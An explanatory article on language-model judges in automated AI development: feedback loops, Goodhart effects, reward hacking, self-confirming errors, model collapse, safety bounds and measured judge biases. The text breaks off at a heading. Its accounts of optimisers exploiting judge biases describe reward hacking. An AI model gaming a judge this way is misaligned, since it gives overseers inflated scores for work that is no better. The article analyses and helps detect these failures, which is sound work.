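# Relying on language-model feedback in automated AI development: errors, self-preference and human oversight

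## How language models came to give the feedback in AI development

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers improve these models, and the products around them, largely by changing something and keeping the change if the results get better. A short program can check whether answers to arithmetic problems have improved, but most writing, advice and analysis has to be read, and for years paid human raters usually did the reading. Since about 2022, developers have given more and more of this work to language models, so that one model grades another's output, or its own, and the grade determines what changes next.

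A language model that scores, ranks or criticises outputs is called a judge. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a judge typically uses criteria or a rubric covering properties such as correctness, relevance and coherence. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often with weights.

### One loop, step by step

Suppose a city housing office receives hundreds of letters a week and wants a short summary of each for its caseworkers. The office starts with a one-line prompt, the written instruction sent to a language model with each letter: "Summarise this letter in three sentences." The model that writes the summaries is called the generator.

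A second model, the judge, receives each letter, its summary and a rubric. The rubric gives four points if the summary states what the writer wants, three if it includes every deadline, two if it adds nothing that isn't in the letter, and one if it keeps to three sentences. The judge returns a total out of ten and a line of criticism, such as "omits the date of the court hearing". The average total across fifty sample letters is 6.8.

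The optimiser then changes the prompt. An optimiser is any process that alters a prompt, program or model to raise the judge's score, and here it is a third model. It reads the current prompt and the judge's criticisms, and adds the line "Begin with any date by which the writer needs a reply." The generator summarises the same fifty letters again, and the judge marks the new summaries. The average is now 7.4, so the new prompt replaces the old one. If the average had dropped, the old prompt would have stayed. A computer can repeat this cycle dozens of times in a night.

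$J(p)$ is the judge's average score for the summaries that prompt $p$ produces. The loop replaces $p$ with $p'$ whenever $J(p') > J(p)$, whatever else differs between their summaries. $J$ is the proxy score, which the loop optimises in place of the office's actual goal that caseworkers know what each letter asks for and by when.

The judge's score can easily differ from the summary's actual quality. Suppose a letter asks for a reply within 28 days of receipt, and the summary gives the deadline as 28 May. A judge that misses the mistake awards all three points for deadlines. A prompt that produces more of these specific dates then scores higher than one that leaves the timing vague, and the loop keeps it. The office could detect this with a reference score, a more trusted measure that the loop does not optimise, such as an experienced caseworker's marks on a sample of summaries.

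### Four uses of the verdict

Self-improvement loops can change things other than prompts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts these loops by what they improve. How long a change lasts also matters, because a judge's mistake lasts as long as the change it led to.

Language-model feedback has the shortest-lived effect when it is used to revise a single answer. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, one model writes a draft, comments on it, and rewrites it using those comments. The same model acts as generator, judge and optimiser, with a different instruction for each role. No training takes place, so wrong comments affect only the answer being revised.

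Changes to prompts and agent code last longer. (An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can open files or execute programs as well as write.) *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a recent example, a prompt-rewriting system called PROCTOR, drawing on months of work on contract analysis, legal compliance review and code-quality assessment. One model, the Critic, reads the cases that the current prompt fails and diagnoses the cause. Another drafts a small edit to the prompt. A third, the Teacher, grades the edit against a rubric that includes, for instance, whether a new rule generalises or fits only one case. A coordinating agent then applies the edit, re-runs the tests, and keeps the edit only if the pass rate on the training cases has not fallen. In the contract work, a case passes when another model judges that the output satisfies a written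 assertion, so models judge both the edit and its results. PROCTOR also has mechanical checks that can overrule the Teacher, which a simpler loop like the one in the housing office lacks.

The third use is rewarding a model in training. The judge's scores are used in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Model feedback first became a serious replacement for human feedback in this use. Laboratories had been hiring people to compare pairs of answers, training a reward model to predict the comparisons, and then training the chatbot to score well on the reward model. In December 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published Constitutional AI, which replaced the human comparisons about harmfulness with a model's. The model first criticises and revises its own answers according to a short list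 of written principles, and learns from the revisions. A model then picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and many such picks train the reward model. People still wrote the principles and compared answers for helpfulness.

Self-Rewarding Language Models, from 2024, dropped the separate reward model. The model that writes the answers also scores them, trains on its own preferences, and repeats the process. As Chen and colleagues describe it, this is meant to improve the answers and the scoring together. But the judge's errors end up in the model's weights, where nobody can pick them out, whereas people can read an edited prompt and reverse the changes.

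The fourth use is automated research, where the judge's verdict determines which experiments to run or which examples to train on. The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI released in 2024, proposed research ideas, scored each for interest, novelty and feasibility, ran experiments, wrote a paper on the results and had a model review it. For selecting training data, the survey by Chen and colleagues includes Self-Verified Distillation, in which a model answers questions without an answer key, checks its own solutions and trains on those that pass. Errors in that check enter the training data and then the next model.

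Some automated development loops work without a language-model judge. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, searches for better algorithms by writing programs and scoring them with an automatic evaluator. Google has used some of the system's discoveries, such as faster matrix-multiplication code, in its own AI infrastructure.

### Why developers use judges

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) identifies replacing human annotation as the original motive for using language models as judges. The main reasons are that people are slow and expensive. A caseworker needs an afternoon to mark fifty summaries, so twenty rounds of the loop would take a month of afternoons, while a language-model judge can finish them overnight. The judge also explains its marks, and an optimiser needs the explanation at least as much as the number, because a mark of 6.8 doesn't show what to change.

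The other reason for using language models is that many tasks have no answer that a program could check. Older automatic measures count the words an output shares with a reference answer, which works badly when many different summaries would be acceptable. Wahi, whose paper mostly documents the errors of language-model judges, still calls them the only scalable option for evaluating meaning.

The case for using language models as judges depended on their agreeing with human raters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) convinced much of the field that they did. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to algebra. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, compared answers in the same way and agreed with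 the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. "Over 80% agreement, the same as between humans" became the standard justification for using a language-model judge.

The figure covers only 859 of 1,343 votes, because it leaves out ties and every case in which GPT-4 changed its vote when the two answers swapped places. When the excluded votes are included and counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random voting. GPT-4 still matches the humans, but both rates are much lower. Agreement also ranged from about 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. An optimiser that compares a prompt with a lightly edited version of itself will usually be working with closely matched pairs.

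Zheng and colleagues reported several biases in their judges and noted that their study focused on helpfulness and largely neglected safety. Later agreement rates vary with the task. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared a judge of argument quality with 288 online participants. The judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other only 56% of the time. These percentages are not quite comparable, because a majority's judgment is more stable than one person's. The 80% figure is therefore best read as a result for one strong judge of its time, on one set of chat questions.

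### Who reviews the changes

Loops with the same generator, judge and optimiser can leave very different amounts of work to people. Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees.

In the first, a person reviews every change. A caseworker at the housing office would read each proposed prompt, and perhaps a few summaries, before the office uses the prompt. Some software companies do the same when they require an engineer to approve code that a model wrote. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

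In the second, a person audits outcomes. The loop runs overnight on the judge's scores alone, and in the morning someone reads twenty summaries and decides whether the final prompt goes live. The survey places almost all published work in this category. The auditor sees the final result and can reject it, but does not see the thirty edits that led to it or the alternatives the judge discarded.

In the third case, the winning prompt goes straight into service. This is a closed loop, in which the judge's verdict decides the next change without a person reviewing it. The boundary between a closed loop and auditing depends on the period considered, since the overnight run is itself a closed loop from evening until morning. A morning audit adds a chance to stop the result before it affects anyone's letters.

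Even a closed loop has people at its start, because somebody chose the task and somebody wrote the first rubric. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much can happen between that start and the result. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their target was a gap. The floor was how well the weak supervisor does alone, the ceiling was how well the strong model does after training on correct answers, and the score was

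$$\frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### How much of the work models now do

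In the autumn of 2026, Reuters reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the AI research and development work inside Anthropic, meaning that it carries out most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). The share had been under 1% in February, and none of the work that Anthropic measured ran with full autonomy. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

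Language-model judges also helped produce figures of this kind. For the 26% figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records. Claude studied how staff had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier to rate whether its agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, according to its report *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The report also states that people still make the larger decisions about what to research, which findings deserve a follow-up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

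Anthropic has also tested models on research decisions. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's idea was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic warns that this is not an even comparison, because it deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement. The judge was also a Claude model choosing between a person's suggestion and another Claude model's, so if judges prefer outputs like their own, that preference could account for part of the 64%.

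## What theory says about optimising against a fallible judge

The housing office's judge gave full marks for deadlines to a summary with the wrong date, and the loop then kept the prompt that produced it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into parts that show where a mistake like this comes in. For an output $y$,

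$$J(y) = Q(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon.$$

The office sees only the judge's total score, which is the sum of three terms. $Q(y)$ is true quality, here how well the summary tells a caseworker what the letter asks for and by when. $B(y)$ is systematic bias, the points that the judge adds or takes away for the same reason every time, such as an extra point for any specific-looking date, right or wrong. $\varepsilon$ is noise, the variation that makes a judge give the same summary a 7 on one reading and an 8 on the next.

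A judge that scores every summary one point too high does not harm the loop, because the ranking stays the same. Bias matters when it differs between candidates, because the optimiser can then raise the score by producing more of whatever earns the extra points. Raising the proxy score without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking. Wang and colleagues define it as the average of $B$ rising during optimisation while the average of $Q$ stays flat or falls.

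### What averaging removes

If the judge marks the same summary $k$ times and the office takes the mean, the variance of the noise falls from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/k$, but $B(y)$ is unchanged because it is the same in every mark.

Several different judges do better, to the extent that their biases differ. Suppose each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of $k$ judges then has error variance

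$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.6$, five judges reduce the variance by about a third, and adding more cannot reduce it below 60% of the original. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites shared errors as one reason ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and finds that a jury of judges still passes on a blind spot its members share.

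More test cases don't remove bias either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for a judge that only passes or fails outputs. If a share $\theta$ of the summaries is good, and the judge passes a share $q_1$ of the good ones and fails a share $q_0$ of the bad ones, its expected pass rate is

$$\theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

If 80% of the summaries are good, and the judge passes 95% of the good ones and catches 70% of the bad ones, the pass rate is 82%. Judging summaries of fifty thousand more letters would estimate the pass rate more precisely, but would not bring it closer to the true 80%.

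The office can estimate $\theta$ from the pass rate if people label a sample to measure $q_1$ and $q_0$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out this correction, with a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of both the labelled sample and the test set. Inside an optimisation loop, though, $q_0$ can change. If the optimiser finds a kind of bad summary that the judge tends to pass, and $q_0$ drops to 40%, the pass rate rises to 88% even though no summary is better. A correction using the old values of $q_1$ and $q_0$ would show this as a rise in $\theta$, so people have to label a sample of the new outputs.

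### Why the winner's score is too high

Noise and bias in the judge's scores both make a loop's selection less reliable. Suppose the optimiser writes 100 candidate prompts, the judge scores each one, and the office keeps the highest-scoring one. Let $Q$ be a candidate's quality and $E$ the judge's total error on it, where $Q$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

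The score $Q + E$ has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages about $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.5$. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's 3.5 is therefore about 1.8 quality and 1.8 error.

The average error across all 100 candidates is zero. The winner's error is large only because candidates that the judge overrates are more likely to win. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating what the item is worth. A loop that compares a new prompt with the old one in each of thirty rounds favours overrated prompts in the same way, but more gradually.

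A perfect judge would have picked a candidate with quality 2.5. If half of the error variance is noise and the other half is bias, averaging many marks per candidate removes the noise and raises the winner's quality from 1.8 to about 2.0, and bias accounts for the remaining shortfall.

Searching more candidates still improves the winner's quality in this example. With 1,000 candidates, the winner scores about 4.6 and has quality 2.3, so the score overstates the gain by a factor of two. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same growing preference for overestimated candidates in models that control robots.

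### When true quality falls

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the better-known wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The mathematical work on the adage is mostly about how bad the results get, which the adage leaves open.

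Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, would class the best-of-100 example as benign. Among the very highest scorers the score carries less and less information about which candidate is better, yet their average quality keeps rising. For normal distributions in general, they show that quality makes up a fixed share of a high score,

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c},$$

where $a$ is the variance of quality, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. Equal variances and no covariance give the one half used above.

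Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than the error does, which keeps the share positive, but without that assumption it can turn negative. If the error has standard deviation 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with quality, because the features that please the judge mostly make summaries worse, the share is $-0.25$. The variance of the score is still 2, so the best of 100 again scores about 3.5, but its quality is now −0.9. Nobody could distinguish the two cases using only the scores. A caseworker could do so by marking a random sample, since this judge's scores depart from true quality across the whole range. Judges that agree with people on ordinary outputs and go wrong only on extreme ones are harder to detect, and normal distributions can't represent them.

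Heavy-tailed error is one way to get such a judge. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but far less rare than under a normal curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers together own a billion pounds, one of them almost certainly owns nearly all of it. Height is not, so two strangers whose heights add up to four metres are probably both tall. When the judge's error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, an enormous score nearly always comes from an enormous error and tells us almost nothing about quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such error is also independent of quality, average quality returns to its pre-selection level as selection becomes stricter. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, quality can grow without limit.

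El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse the decline when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, average quality first rises and then drops sharply to 0.5, the value for a candidate picked at random. During the drop, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top candidates. The drop begins roughly when the loop keeps a smaller fraction of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ here is the correlation between score and quality over all candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, it would be unwise to select more strictly than the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1%, as best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995, far higher than agreement rates of 66% or 85% suggest.

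It is uncertain how far this applies to real judges. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic version of the problem, and a score out of ten is bounded. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main worry for a loop like the housing office's.

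The bigger worry is that the judge's error may depend on the quality of the output, and Kwa and colleagues themselves doubt that the two are independent in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the judge's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but extreme errors are more common for bad outputs. Selecting for high scores then lowers quality without limit. They also simulated a recommendation system whose measure of success underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape a user's wishes. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but of 100,000 settings, the one that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. They warn against reading much into such a simple simulation, but conclude that correlation with the goal "should not count as a strong argument for the safety"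 of maximising a measure.

Even an ordinary rubric can produce this dependence. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that when a proxy counts only some of what matters, and everything that matters competes for limited resources, optimisation moves resources away from whatever the proxy leaves out, and that under fairly general conditions true value eventually falls. The housing office limits summaries to three sentences, and its rubric has no separate item for whether the writer is in danger. Describing a second deadline therefore leaves less room to mention danger.

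A rubric can also reward non-committal answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on legal reasoning, shows that they are the best policy if the proxy rewards surface features and doesn't penalise abstaining. Even a small flaw in the proxy can make the wrong policy score highest. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is correct except that it gives an intermediate state one-twentieth of the final reward. Continuing to the goal involves long stretches without any reward, so the highest-scoring policy is to stay in the intermediate state permanently.

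Optimising against a flawed proxy doesn't always reduce true quality. Khalaf and colleagues show that as selection gets stricter, true quality can keep rising, rise then fall, fall then rise, or keep falling. Under their assumptions, quality changes direction at most once, so a developer with reference scores can look for the peak and stop there. More complicated relations between score and quality can produce more changes of direction. For log-normal error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found numerically that quality rises, falls and rises again, though they are unsure how reliable the computation is.

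Khalaf and colleagues also suggest hedging, for instance by choosing at random among high scorers instead of always taking the top one. Random choice helped only modestly on the robot models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unfamiliar-looking answers, where the reward model is least certain. Choosing how much to hedge still requires some knowledge of true quality, which a loop that runs on the judge's scores alone lacks.

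### One model as generator and judge

When the same model generates and judges the output, the judge is likely to repeat the generator's mistakes. Suppose the generator summarises letters and gets 10% of deadlines wrong, and the judge misses 10% of those errors, whatever their cause. Then 1% of summaries are both wrong and approved. If the judge instead misreads the letter in the same way as the generator in 60% of the cases where the generator is wrong, 6% of summaries are both wrong and approved. Repeating the check can't catch these shared errors.

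In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. In one common method, the model answers a question many times and rewards every answer that matches the majority. Suppose that out of ten answers, seven give the same wrong result, two are right and one is wrong in some other way. The seven are wrongly rewarded and the two correct answers receive nothing, so nine of the ten rewards are mistaken. If only four answers had agreed on the wrong result, with two right and the rest scattered, six rewards would have been mistaken. The more confident the model is in a mistake, the more strongly training reinforces it. When the majority is right, none of the rewards are mistaken, so the method can look excellent on questions the model already handles well.

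A less extreme rule rewards each answer in proportion to how common it is, so the seven matching wrong answers get 0.7 each and the two correct ones get 0.2 each. This cuts the average error in the example from 0.9 to 0.66, but the wrong answer still gets a higher reward than the right one. In controlled tests, Tan and colleagues found that rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Pooling answers from several different models reduced the problem, because when one model is confidently wrong, another often gives a different answer.

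### Does a loop that feeds on itself have to get worse?

Some loops train the next model on text that the current one wrote. Over several generations, this can lead to a decline in performance called model collapse. A finite sample of one model's text will leave out some rare cases, so the next model can't learn them or pass them on. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes an early stage, in which these rare cases disappear, from a late one, in which the outputs shrink to a narrow range that no longer resembles the original data. The housing office's model might first lose the ability to handle an uncommon type of tenancy, and the average score over fifty typical letters would barely change.

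*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simplified case with normally distributed data, collapse is unavoidable if each generation's synthetic data completely replaces the real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also concludes that collapse is unavoidable when training on synthetic data alone.

The main objection to the theory is that it assumes the original data is completely replaced, which developers can avoid. According to the review, keeping the original data and adding to it reduces the decline, and *The Deterministic Horizon* finds that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These two results are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

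Another reply is that developers filter synthetic data before they train on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a model generates data, an outside verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on what is left. The paper uses linear regression, where the model estimates unknown coefficients. The verifier accepts data points that are close enough to what its own estimate of those coefficients predicts. Filtering brings in outside information and reduces random error, so the model can improve at first, and it doesn't collapse.

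In the long run, however, the model's estimate converges to the verifier's. If the correct value is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 9, a model that starts at 6 will improve until it reaches 9, but one that starts at 9.6 will also end up at 9 and become less accurate. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not the value it converges to. Yi and colleagues saw early gains in practice too. An image model that began with 500 handwritten digits produced sharp ones after 40 rounds of filtered retraining, while the same model without the filter degenerated. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data beat the full human-written dataset.

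Chen and colleagues seem right to conclude that a completely closed loop degrades, that practical systems don't have to be closed, and that nobody knows how little outside information is enough. But when the judge is a language model, the regression result matters at least as much as collapse, because a loop can avoid collapse and still end up with the judge's mistakes.

### Which signals can be trusted

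Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can steer a loop by reliability. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers that test every step of a mathematical argument, rank highest. A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, so a loop can run against it indefinitely. Execution feedback from tests, compilers and benchmarks comes next. A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong, because the tests cover only some inputs. Learned judges, including reward models and language-model judges, rank lower still, because they are limited by their own competence and the optimiser can exploit their preferences. The weakest signals are a model's own confidence and its agreement with itself.

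The more reliable signals cover fewer tasks. At the housing office, a few lines of code could check that a summary has three sentences and that every date in it also appears in the letter. This deterministic check, whose result doesn't depend on a model's judgement, would have caught the invented "28 May". But such code can't decide whether the summary states what the writer wants.

According to the survey, the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking, though Chen and colleagues call this "a qualitative pattern" and say it is not a measured law. The pattern can't show how much of the success is due to the checker, because mathematics and programming, which have the best checkers, may also suit automated search for other reasons. The ranking also takes the goal as given. A proof checker will accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem, and a loop can have an excellent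 signal for a goal that is no longer worth pursuing.

### Why approval is not a guarantee

Even with a perfectly accurate judge, an average score over several criteria doesn't show how often any one of them fails. If the housing office's final prompt averages 9.6 out of ten and the rubric gives three points for deadlines, the missing 0.4 could mean that 13% of summaries leave the deadlines out.

A safety guarantee is a justified claim that a stated harm stays below a stated rate under stated conditions. To make one, the office would have to name the harm, for example "the summary omits or misstates a court date". It would need to run checks that don't depend on the judge or the optimiser, using letters the optimiser never saw. It would also have to keep the model, the prompt and the kind of letter the same as in the test.

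If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $q \approx 3/n$. So if 3,000 correctly checked letters contain no failures, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. At 300 letters a week, a rate of 0.1% would still mean about fifteen missed court dates a year.

Medical researchers use this rule of three for side effects that a trial didn't observe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection was before drawing conclusions from zero events. If the office's checkers notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 0.2%, and if they can't recognise a certain kind of failure, the rule gives no limit for that kind. A language-model judge would also raise false alarms. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to convert an allowed failure rate into the rate at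 which an imperfect judge would flag cases, using a small set of cases with known answers. At an allowed failure rate of 1%, a judge that detects 80% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good summaries would flag about 3.8% of all summaries, and most of those flags would be false.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If only 150 of the 3,000 letters came from tenants writing in a second language, the limit for those tenants is 2%. A hundred rewordings of each of thirty letters do not count as 3,000 independent cases.

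An honest claim of this kind is narrow, as one language-model loop shows. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates plain-language requests into a formal language for engineering designs and revises each translation until a checker finds no errors. All 604 test cases eventually passed, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5%. The paper limits this bound to cases drawn from the same mixture of requests and four models. The bound also covers only failure to pass the checker, and a design can follow the rules of the language and still be the wrong design.

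The limit no longer applies once the system changes, and an optimisation loop changes it repeatedly. If the loop makes thirty edits in a night, testing every version to the same standard would take 90,000 checked letters. Testing only the final version would take 3,000. But if the office responds to each failure by running the loop again and retesting on the same letters, a version will eventually pass by luck.

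When an agent can try something repeatedly, the same record of failed tests can support very different claims about risk. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages, where an agent has failed all ten of its attempts at each stage. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent can be allowed if we want to be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but ten if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in deployment than it was from the prepared starting points in the test, an assumption the test doesn't check.

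## Tests of what judges get wrong

The harm from a fallible judge depends on how large its biases are and how often it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Researchers measure both by testing judges on outputs with known correct verdicts.

A tester can edit an output in a way that should change the verdict, such as adding a mistake, or in a way that should not, such as paraphrasing it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does both. At the housing office, someone could change "12 June" to "21 June" in a summary and check that the mark falls, then turn the correct summary into bullet points and check that the mark stays the same. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses simple code to cut off the last sentences, alter numbers or delete names. The code can also repeat sentences, which makes an answer longer and strictly worse, so a judge that scores the padded version higher is rewarding length.

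In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) separated bias from noise by sending every original prompt twice and subtracting the changes that repetition alone produced. If swapping two answers changes 11% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4%, the excess is 7 percentage points.

### The order of the answers

Many judges favour an answer because of its position, whether first or second. Lukassen and colleagues measured this bias at 37 and 21 points for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five slightly older judges pairs of identical answers, where the right verdict is a tie. The judges chose the first answer at most 4 percentage points more often than the second.

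Other recent tests found much larger order effects. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose the better of two summaries, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026) averaged 31%, and three small models in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ranged from 25% to 76%. Judges can also differ sharply on the same data. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no order bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts, choosing whichever summary came second in 794 of them.

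The studies disagree about position bias partly because they measure it differently. A judge can easily avoid favouring a position if it is allowed to call a tie between identical answers, but it has no such option when it must choose between two similar summaries. The raw reversal rates also include random changes, which Lukassen and colleagues subtract.

Irrelevant changes are most likely to reverse close decisions, which are common when a loop compares an edited prompt with its predecessor. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which are mostly language models retrained to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Across most of their tests, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of the verdicts to which these models had assigned a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

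Asking a judge to compare two answers in both orders and averaging the results cancels its preference for a position, but doubles the number of judgments needed. Repeating the question in the same order doesn't help. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges and found severe order bias in two judges already in production use, even though both had a test–retest reliability above 0.95. A judge that marks one output at a time, like the housing office's, avoids this problem because it doesn't compare answers. But *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria and score options in a rubric can also affect the result.

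### Length, layout and tone

The direction of length bias depends on the judge. Soumik expanded answers to nearly three times their length without improving them. Llama 3.3 chose the long version 44 percentage points more often than the short one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 points more often, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the short version 12 points more often. All five judges in this study usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was missing part of its content. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, though they used only one rubric for comparing pairs. The judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked down padded answers. Adding a standard penalty for long answers could therefore make some judges worse.

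Layout had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Given the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type), four of the five judges preferred markdown by 40 to 76 percentage points, and GPT-4o by only 10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. Thirty pairs give only a rough idea of what readers want, but the gap between the annotators and those judges is large.

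*Auditing the Judge*, by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for biases in cases where a model's verdict conflicts with human preferences, rather than starting from a list of suspected ones. It identifies features that might explain the conflicts and edits them into cases where the model and the people had agreed. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the study drew on 1,830 conflicts in five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average, a professional tone 15.4%, and technical jargon 8.3%. GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts after the list rewrite and 36.6% after a change of length.

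These figures seem to conflict with Soumik's, in which GPT-4o was nearly neutral on both length and layout. The results may differ because Soumik's score measures net preference, while *Auditing the Judge* counts every reversal. A judge that favours long answers in half of the cases and short ones in the other half has a net score of zero, so a score near zero is weak evidence that a judge ignores presentation. The results may also differ because rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list could change more than its layout.

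There is less evidence on confident language. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes an assertive tone among its twelve biases and finds that strong judges remain susceptible to several of them. The results on emotional tone are clearer. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer that sounded cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language-model judges were similarly affected. Some of that drop may be reasonable, because the two answers differed mainly in clarity and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear.

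In the test of invented citations, the result depended on which answer the tester edited. Adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised the median typed decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, because these models distrusted the citation. Adding one to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%. On a benchmark that adds fake citations only to worse answers, this bias would look like an improvement in accuracy.

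### Mistakes that judges pass

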